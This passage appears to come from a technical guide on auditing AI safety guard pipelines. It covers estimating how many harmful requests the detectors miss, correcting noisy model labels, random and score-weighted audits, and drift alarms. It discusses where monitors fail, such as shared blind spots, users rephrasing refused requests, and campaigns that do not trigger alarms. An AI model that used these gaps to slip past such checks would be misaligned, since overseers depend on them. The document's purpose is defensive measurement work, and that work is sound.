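In the model that assumed independence, this consistency counted as evidence of accuracy. The model underestimated the judges' total error rate in all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and question set, typically by 31 percentage points. None of its 95% intervals for the false positive rate contained the true value.

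Zhang and Martinez then let each question have its own probability of a positive verdict, drawn from a beta distribution, as Lloyd and Frommer did for repeated bowel cancer tests. On the balanced set, the new intervals contained the true false positive rate 90% of the time, but their average width rose from 4 to 53 percentage points, so they would rarely show which of two judges was better.

Where the judge was better than chance, human labels for a tenth of the questions cut the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 12 percentage points to 3. The researchers chose the labelled questions to match the true mix of correct and incorrect answers, so a simple random sample would have done somewhat less well.

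### When the reference label is wrong

All the label-based corrections so far assume that the labels are correct. In practice, the labels may come from a hurried reviewer or another language model. When harm is rare, even a low rate of labelling errors can badly distort an estimate.

Suppose a language model labels all one million requests in the constructed example. It recognises 90% of harmful requests and mislabels only 0.1% of harmless ones, and its errors are unrelated to those of the guards. It labels about 807 of the flagged requests as harmful. It also labels 1,092 of the requests that passed as harmful, but 984 of these are mistakes. Based on these labels, the pipeline's recall appears to be 807 of 1,899, or 42%, when it is actually 88%.

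If the labeller misses the same cases as the guards, the pipeline's recall can instead be overestimated. A labeller that recognised only what the guards had flagged would produce an estimated recall of 100%. Stahlmann and colleagues explain that the direction and size of the bias depend on whether the errors of the test and the reference standard are related.

This is another reason to hide the detectors' verdicts from reviewers. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the human labellers' form showed the automatic judge's verdict, which would have drawn their answers towards the judge's.

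An operator who knows the labeller's error rates can correct for them. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives such a correction for human labels used to test an automatic judge, but the correction requires the human's and the judge's errors to be independent. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) uses the split between several people's votes to express how uncertain the true label is, rather than treating any human vote as final.

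### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The simplest correction of this kind is for prevalence. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978:

true prevalence = (share labelled positive − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

In the example, the language model labels 1,899 requests in a million as harmful, or 0.1899%. Subtracting its false positive rate of 0.1% leaves 0.0899%, and dividing that by 0.899 gives 0.1%, the true rate of 1,000 requests in a million.

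This correction works only if the operator knows the false positive rate very precisely. Suppose reviewers estimate it by checking the model on 1,000 harmless requests. They expect one mistake, but could easily see none or two. The corrected estimate is 2,110 harmful requests if they see none and −112 if they see two.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues applied the correction to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). They considered a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. The raw score it gives a model is too high if the model's true accuracy is below 75% and too low if it is above 75%.

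They then tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the votes used for calibration, the correction reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six chatbots. Its 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time.

However, for all seven judges they tried on this benchmark, the corrected estimate was no more precise than estimating the win rate directly from the same number of human labels. The correction is therefore no substitute for labels, and it improves precision only when the judge is very accurate or the task is easier.

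The size of the correction depends on the raw rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%, to decide whether two reviewers had made the same criticism. With those error rates, the formula leaves a raw rate of 20% at 20% but lowers a raw rate of 5% to about 2%, and harmful requests are usually far rarer than that.

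*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated specificity for one film catalogue from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the formula also becomes unstable when the judge is barely better than chance, because the divisor is then close to zero.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a more complete failure in a live system whose judge caught only about a fifth of known problems. In one batch, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the judge flagged none. The formula can't produce a positive estimate from zero flags, whatever error rates the analyst puts into it.

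An operator who only needs to know whether harm exceeds a limit can adjust the limit instead. In the example, the approach in *Noisy but Valid* (2026) changes a limit of 0.1% of requests being truly harmful to a limit of 0.19% of requests that the model labels harmful. This adjustment uses the same two error rates, so it is equally sensitive to mistakes in them.

### Error rates that don't travel

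Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when prevalence changes, provided the labeller's recall and false positive rate stay the same. That condition is doubtful for traffic a detector has already filtered.

Suppose reviewers measure the language model's recall on harmful requests that the pipeline flagged, because those are easy to find, and get 90%. The 120 harmful requests that got through are harder to recognise, and the model identifies only half of them. The Rogan–Gladen correction would then estimate that about 67 got through, and the pipeline's recall would appear to be 93% instead of 88%.

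Ameur and colleagues worked out how large this error is in general and tested its effects on four simulated AI agents that produced different kinds of runs. They corrected every agent's score with the same two error rates, measured precisely on a separate set of runs. The corrected success rates were wrong by up to 25 percentage points on average, and they never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 repetitions.

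They also had simulated reviewers label a random sample of each agent's runs, and used those labels to correct the judge with the doubly robust method. The average error was then below 0.3 percentage points for every agent, even though the judge's accuracy varied across agents.

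## A random audit that runs every detector

Random sampling can correct a judge's labels, and it can also recover B's missing verdicts. A full-run audit selects requests at random with a known probability and runs every detector on them, without changing the outcome for the user. This restores positivity, because every request then has a nonzero chance of getting a verdict from B.

### Running B on the requests A flagged

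In the constructed example, running B on all 10,790 requests that A flags adds only about 1% to B's workload. The extra runs can happen in the background after the user has received a refusal, so they don't delay the response.

The added workload is this small because flags are rare. If A flagged 30% of traffic, running B on everything would add 43% to B's workload, and the operator would have a better reason to audit only a sample.

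The labels may cost more than the runs. If reviewers don't already read everything A flags, the operator could audit a random 10% of A's flags, or 1,079 requests. About 80 of these would be harmful, and B would flag about 72 of the 80. The log and its labels already show that A catches 80% of harmful requests and that B catches another 8%, so:

B's recall = 8% + 80% × (72 / 80) = 80%

The share 72/80 has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 3.4 percentage points. Multiplying by 80% gives a standard error of 2.7 points for B's recall, so its 95% confidence interval is about 75% to 85%. From the log alone, B's recall could be anywhere from 8% to 88%. With a 1% audit, the standard error of B's recall would be 8.5 points.

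The same 10% audit measures B's false positive rate far more precisely. It includes about 999 of A's false alarms, and B flags half of them. The standard error on B's overall false positive rate is under 0.02 percentage points.

These recall figures assume that the operator knows there are 1,000 harmful requests. In practice, the operator knows about the 880 that the pipeline caught but not the 120 that both detectors missed. In a full run, B catches 800 harmful requests, so its recall is 800 / (880 + number missed by both). That is 85% if both detectors missed 60 and 75% if they missed 180.

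### The cost in an escalation cascade

If A and B form an escalation cascade, B normally runs on only 10,790 requests, so running it on every request would multiply its workload by 93. Anthropic's probe escalates 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. Running that classifier on all traffic, even in a shadow deployment, would multiply its workload by about 18. Running it on a random 1% of the exchanges that the probe did not escalate would add about 17%.

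Small samples aren't very informative in a cascade, because they contain few harmful requests. Suppose the operator runs B on a random 10% of the requests A passed. That takes 98,921 extra runs, about nine times B's normal workload. The sample contains about 20 harmful requests. B flags eight of them and about 500 harmless ones, and reviewers have to read all the flagged requests to find the eight. Scaling up by ten gives the correct figure of 80 extra catches, but with a standard error of about 27.

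### How many passed requests to label

Running every detector doesn't reveal the harmful requests that all of them passed. In the halting pipeline, only one in 8,200 passed requests is harmful.

Content moderation has the same problem. The EU's Digital Services Act requires social media platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that "accuracy" should mean precision and recall. They give the example of a ten-keyword filter that was nearly 95% accurate on 1.7 million comments but caught only a third of the toxic ones.

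To estimate recall, they label a sample of the content that moderation left up. If a share *p* of that content is harmful, the number of random labels needed to estimate *p* to within 20%, with 95% confidence, is:

labels = (1 − *p*) / *p* × (1.96 / 0.2)²

This gives about 96,000 labels when one item in 1,000 is harmful, and about 787,000 when one in 8,200 is. A service with enough traffic could collect 787,000 labels, but reviewers would spend about 13,000 hours reading if each item took a minute.

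An operator may not need such a precise estimate, because an error in the number of misses causes a smaller error in recall:

error in recall ≈ recall × (1 − recall) × relative error in the number of misses

When recall is 88%, a 20% error in the number of misses changes the estimated recall by only about two percentage points. If the operator accepts a 50% error in the number of misses, the range for recall is 83% to 94%, and reviewers must provide about 126,000 labels, which is still more than most operators could collect regularly.

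### Sampling by score

Reviewers can find more of the missed requests by reading mainly the passed requests with high detector scores. Both detectors have already scored every request that passed, so no extra scoring is needed.

Suppose the 20,000 highest-scoring passed requests contain 90 of the 120 harmful ones, and the other 964,135 contain the remaining 30. Reviewers read 5,000 requests from each group. They find 22 or 23 harmful requests in the first group and usually none in the second.

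Without weights, the operator would estimate that the pipeline missed more than 2,000 harmful requests. The operator corrects the estimate with inverse probability weighting, as with the selective biopsies. Reviewers read a quarter of the first group, so each request they read there counts as four. Each request they read in the second group counts as 193. The 22 or 23 harmful requests therefore represent about 90.

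The other 30 are harder to estimate. In about one audit in seven, reviewers find a harmful request in the second group, which adds 193 to the estimate. In the rest, they find none, and the estimate stays near 90. The average over many audits is the correct 120, but hardly any single audit gives that figure.

An operator who finds nothing in the second group should therefore report an upper limit as well. Finding none in 5,000 is consistent with as many as 710 harmful requests in that group. This limit is looser than the 361 from 10,000 random labels because only half of the labels went to low-scoring requests. Sampling by score gives a much better estimate of high-scoring misses but a less precise estimate of low-scoring ones.

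Pinterest has used this kind of sampling every day for more than a year to measure how often users see content that violates its policies. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system. It gives each item a weight based on its number of views and its risk score. For AI requests, which each count once, the formula reduces to:

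weight = score + floor

The floor is a small positive number that gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance of selection. With a floor of 0.01, a request that scores 0.49 has a weight of 0.50 and one that scores zero has a weight of 0.01, so the first is about 50 times as likely to reach a reviewer. Items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median, so that new content isn't left out.

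To draw the sample, the program picks a random number *U* between 0 and 1 for each item, calculates −log(*U*) / weight, and keeps the items with the smallest results. It stores the cutoff, from which the operator can later work out each item's chance of selection:

chance of selection ≈ 1 − exp(−weight × cutoff)

With a cutoff of 0.02, the request with a weight of 0.50 had about a 1% chance of being sampled, so it counts as 100 requests. The request with a weight of 0.01 had a 0.02% chance, so it counts as 5,000.

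Because the weights correct for the unequal sampling, a change in the risk scores can make the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Raising the scores to a power concentrates the sample further on risky content, but Dobi and colleagues advise against doing this too aggressively. In their simulations, performance deteriorated sharply with powers above about two.

Estimates of how many labels this saves vary widely. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, divided items into groups and sampled by score within each group. In one data set, the classifier was wrong on 0.44% of 342,035 items. With 500 labels, their method was as precise as random sampling with 6.3 times as many, and with 2,500 labels it was as precise as random sampling with 4.5 times as many. On a small breast cancer data set, sampling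 by score alone did no better than random sampling because the scores were a poor guide to the errors, but grouping the items first made the estimate more precise.

A ratio of 6.3 would reduce the 787,000 labels in the constructed example to about 125,000. But the missed requests in the example are 36 times rarer than the errors in that data set, so the reduction could be quite different.

Wei and colleagues got a smaller reduction in labelling on Reddit. They used a classifier to sort comments into eight equal groups by score, labelled 50 from each, and used the results to decide where further labels would be most useful. This reduced the number of labels needed to estimate the share of personal attacks by 15% to 42%, depending on the forum. Attacks made up 1.5% to 7% of visible comments. The same pilot would be almost useless in the constructed example, because even if all 120 missed requests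 were in the highest-scoring group of about 123,000, 50 labels from that group would have only a one-in-twenty chance of finding any.

### Correcting a model's labels with a few human ones

A language model can label every passed request much more cheaply than reviewers can, but its labels contain errors. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) tested what happens when researchers treat a model's predictions as if they were true. In every application, the resulting confidence interval failed to contain the true value. The method it proposes uses human labels for a random sample to correct the predictions:

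estimate = average prediction on all items + average of (human label − prediction) on the labelled items

This is the doubly robust estimate from the cancer imaging example, with selection probabilities that the operator knows.

It can work badly when harm is rare. Of the passed requests, the language model from the previous section labels 1,092 as harmful, but only 108 of them are. A random sample of 10,000 will contain about 11 of these 1,092 requests and about one truly harmful request. Each request in the sample stands for 98.4, so the estimated number of misses is:

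1,092 + 98.4 × (1 − 11) = 108

That is close to 120, but if the sample had contained 15 of the 1,092 instead of 11, the estimate would have been −286. The standard error is 313, almost three times the standard error of 109 from using the same human labels without the model.

The solution is to multiply the predictions by a weight below one. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the predictions are biased. The best weight here is about 0.1, which reduces the standard error to 104. An operator can't choose the weight reliably from a sample with one harmful request, so it is better to set it beforehand, using earlier audits.

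Even with the best weight, the model hardly helps. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a rule of thumb that explains why. The share of human labels saved is about equal to the squared correlation between the predictions and the truth. When harm is rare, their formula for yes-or-no labels reduces to:

share of labels saved ≈ model's recall × model's precision

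The model's recall is 90%, but its precision on passed requests is about 10%, so it saves 9% of the labels. If it mislabelled only one harmless request in 100,000, its precision would be 92% and it would save about 82%.

Chen and colleagues also show that yes-or-no predictions can't save more than this in a large random sample. To save more, the operator has to change which requests reviewers read. Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* by collecting more human labels where the models' predictions leave the most uncertainty. Their method can also choose between models with different costs. In their experiments, it could produce narrower confidence intervals than single-model methods, though the size of the gain varied.

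In a simple version for the constructed example, reviewers read all 1,092 requests that the model labels as harmful and a random sample of 8,908 from the rest. The next table compares the options, each with 10,000 human labels.

| How the operator uses the labels | Harmful requests reviewers find, on average | Standard error of the estimated 120 misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 1.2 | 109 |
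| Random sample, with the model's predictions at full weight | 1.2 | 313 |
| Random sample, with the model's predictions at the best weight | 1.2 | 104 |
| Half from the 20,000 highest scores, half from the rest | 23 | 78 |
| All 1,092 that the model labels harmful, the rest at random | 108 | 36 |

The last option is as precise as random sampling with about nine times as many labels, but that precision depends on the model recognising what the guards missed. If the model shares their blind spots and recognises only half of the 120 misses, the standard error rises to 81. More than half the time, reviewers will find no harmful requests in the random part, and the operator will estimate 60 misses and a recall of 94%, when the true recall is 88%. The upper limit on misses would still be correct, at about 465, which corresponds to a recall of at least 65%. It therefore makes sense to use a different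 kind of model from the guards, and to keep a substantial random sample of the requests it considers harmless.

A model can also replace most of the human reviewers. Dobi and colleagues report that language-model labelling at Pinterest cut costs more than tenfold. They check the model against human labels on a random part of the same weighted sample, because error rates measured on a convenient test set may not apply to that sample. They recommend the Rogan–Gladen correction once the model's false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence. In the constructed example, the model's false positive rate of 0.1% far exceeds that threshold.

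### The verification tax

In *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026) proved several limits on auditing the calibration of AI systems that rarely make mistakes. Calibration is how well a system's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated detector gives a set of requests a 90% probability of harm, 90% of them are harmful.

Write *m* for the number of labels, *ε* for the error rate, and *L* for how quickly the gap between confidence and accuracy can change as confidence changes. If the auditor labels random items, the error in the estimated average gap can't shrink faster than about:

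(*Lε* / *m*)^(1/3)

Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many labels. Wang calls this the verification tax. If the auditor can choose which confidence levels to test, the error is proportional to √(*ε* / *m*), and halving it takes four times as many labels.

Estimating recall doesn't incur this tax, because the number of misses is estimated from a simple proportion. Even with random sampling, the standard error of a small proportion is already √(*ε* / *m*). With an error rate of one in 8,200 and 10,000 labels, it is 0.011%, or the 109 requests in the table. Wang's figures for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, show the same difference. Its 14,042 questions are enough to measure accuracy to within about 0.6 percentage points, but calibration only to within about 2.8.

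Wang also shows that when *m* × *ε* is well below one, no method can detect a calibration error as large as the error rate itself. For the passed requests, *m* × *ε* reaches one at about 8,200 labels, the size at which a random sample contains one miss on average. The operator has to use the error rate among passed requests for this calculation. The pipeline's overall error rate is 1.5%, nearly all of it false alarms, and using it would put the threshold at only 66 labels.

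The cube-root limit also assumes that the gap between confidence and accuracy changes gradually and that many of the scores are close to 1 − *ε*. Traffic that is almost all harmless could well meet the second condition. A new kind of attack that always receives the same low score could violate the first.

Wang also proves that without labels, no method can guarantee an error below 0.5 on a scale from zero to one, even with a very capable model as the judge. The proof compares a well-calibrated system with a badly calibrated one that produces identical outputs. This is a worst case in which the judge's verdicts may be unrelated to the truth. It no longer applies once an operator has measured the judge's accuracy against human labels.

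Recall depends only on the pipeline's final decisions, so reviewers need the same number of labels to estimate a given miss rate whether the pipeline contains two detectors or ten. The result that seems most alarming for a guard pipeline, that the number of labels needed for verification grows exponentially with the number of stages, therefore doesn't apply to estimating recall. That result assumes that calibration errors build up in the worst possible way from stage to stage. If a stage's output can jump suddenly, as a detector's does at its threshold, the theorem implies that no number of labels is enough for verification.

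### What to log

An audit is much easier if the log already contains the right information.

| What to record for each detector and request | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Whether the detector ran, was skipped, was cancelled, failed or had nothing to check | Counting skips as passes lowers B's logged recall from 40% to 8% |
| The raw score and the threshold | The operator can sample by score and test other thresholds |
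| The detector's version and settings | A later run may use a newer model |
| The text the detector received | An earlier step may have masked or shortened it |
| The probability that the audit would select the request | The weights depend on it |
| An identifier for the user or conversation | Repeated attempts by one person aren't independent |

The program should select requests with a random number and record each request's probability of selection at the time. If an engineer picks interesting cases by hand, nobody can work out the weights afterwards.

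Some products can return every verdict without changes to the detectors. In OpenAI's Guardrails, setting `suppress_tripwire=True` returns a list of all the results instead of raising an error. The operator's code then has to handle any violation, so a mistake in that code could let a harmful reply reach the user. It is safer to use the setting on a copy of the traffic and leave the live pipeline unchanged.

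Protect AI recommends running LLM Guard's slower scanners on only a sample of requests, especially when the system is busy. This is meant to reduce delays, but the results can also serve as an audit if requests are selected at random and the log records the probability of selection. If that probability changes with load, the log has to record it for each request, because an attack may be causing the load. Requests outside the sample don't get the slower scanners' protection. Protect AI also suggests running scanners asynchronously, which would let a slow scanner check requests without making users wait.

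### Missing text and missing replies

An operator can't run B on a request after the service has deleted it. If privacy rules or a contract require quick deletion, the operator can run B immediately after A flags the request and log the verdict and score without the text. Reviewers need the text to label the request, so they have to finish before the service deletes it.

Some customers may not allow the operator to keep or read any of their traffic. Their requests can't be labeled, so the estimates don't cover them. Weighting can't fix this gap, which matters if these customers' traffic differs from the rest.

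Running B immediately also avoids a change of version. If B runs later, the operator can test whether the version matters by rerunning B on some requests it checked live and comparing the verdicts. If B caught 80 of the 200 harmful requests that reached it live but catches 100 of them in the later run, the operator shouldn't combine the two sets of verdicts.

When the second detector checks replies, the operator has to generate the missing reply to a blocked prompt in an isolated system that doesn't show it to the user. Doing this for the 15,865 requests that the example pipeline blocks would add about 1.6% to the number of replies the main model generates. Reviewers have to label the reply separately from the prompt, because the model may refuse a harmful prompt, and the output detector should pass that harmless reply. The model may also answer the same prompt differently each time, so a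 single reply is only a rough guide to what the output detector would have checked.

Agents are even harder to audit, because an agent that continues after a blocked action might send emails or delete files. The audit would therefore need simulated tools, and its results would depend on how realistic the simulation was.

### Rephrased requests and shifting traffic

People often rephrase a request after a refusal. Suppose the 80 harmful requests in the 10% audit came from 16 people who each sent five versions, and B gave the same verdict on all five versions from each person. The audit would contain 16 independent observations instead of 80, and the standard error on B's recall would be about 6 percentage points instead of 2.7. The operator can account for this by selecting users or conversations at random, including all their requests, and calculating the uncertainty from the differences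 between those users or conversations.

Rephrasing also limits what the audit can predict. The audit shows what B would do with the requests the service received while A was running. If the operator removed A, some people would get an answer the first time and never rephrase, while others might learn to avoid B instead. No audit of the old traffic can measure how this would change the mix of requests.

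Running B on all of A's flags yields 800 harmful requests per million requests, but a 1% audit needs 100 million requests to collect that many. During that time, the operator may update A or users may find a new kind of attack, so the combined results might not describe any single period.

The block rate may not reveal such a change. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) point out that harm a classifier misses doesn't change its number of blocks. They trained probes on the classifier's internal activations to estimate how likely each verdict was to be wrong. When the estimates got worse, an alarm triggered an audit with human or model labels, and they used those labels to retrain the probes.

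To test the alarm, they added a new category of harm to recorded traffic and gradually increased its share to 30%. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, by which point the new category made up a median of 11.5% of traffic. It also gave 14 false alarms in 90 runs without any change. In a separate test of 100 such changes, retraining restored performance to within the set tolerances in 79 cases, with a median of 600 labels per case.

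The monitor needed little labelling because the new harm was common. When the alarm went off, harmful items from the new category that the classifier had missed made up roughly 1% to 5% of traffic. In the constructed example, missed requests make up about 0.012%. A monitor of this kind might catch a large attack campaign but probably wouldn't detect a doubling of misses from 120 to 240 per million.

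Sandoval and Topcu also tested five sequences of campaigns, two of which ended with a campaign that didn't trigger the alarm. Without an alarm there was no audit and no labels, so they couldn't confirm whether the change was harmless. If an operator audits only after an alarm, requests that arrive while the monitor is silent have no chance of selection. A small random audit every day would give them one.
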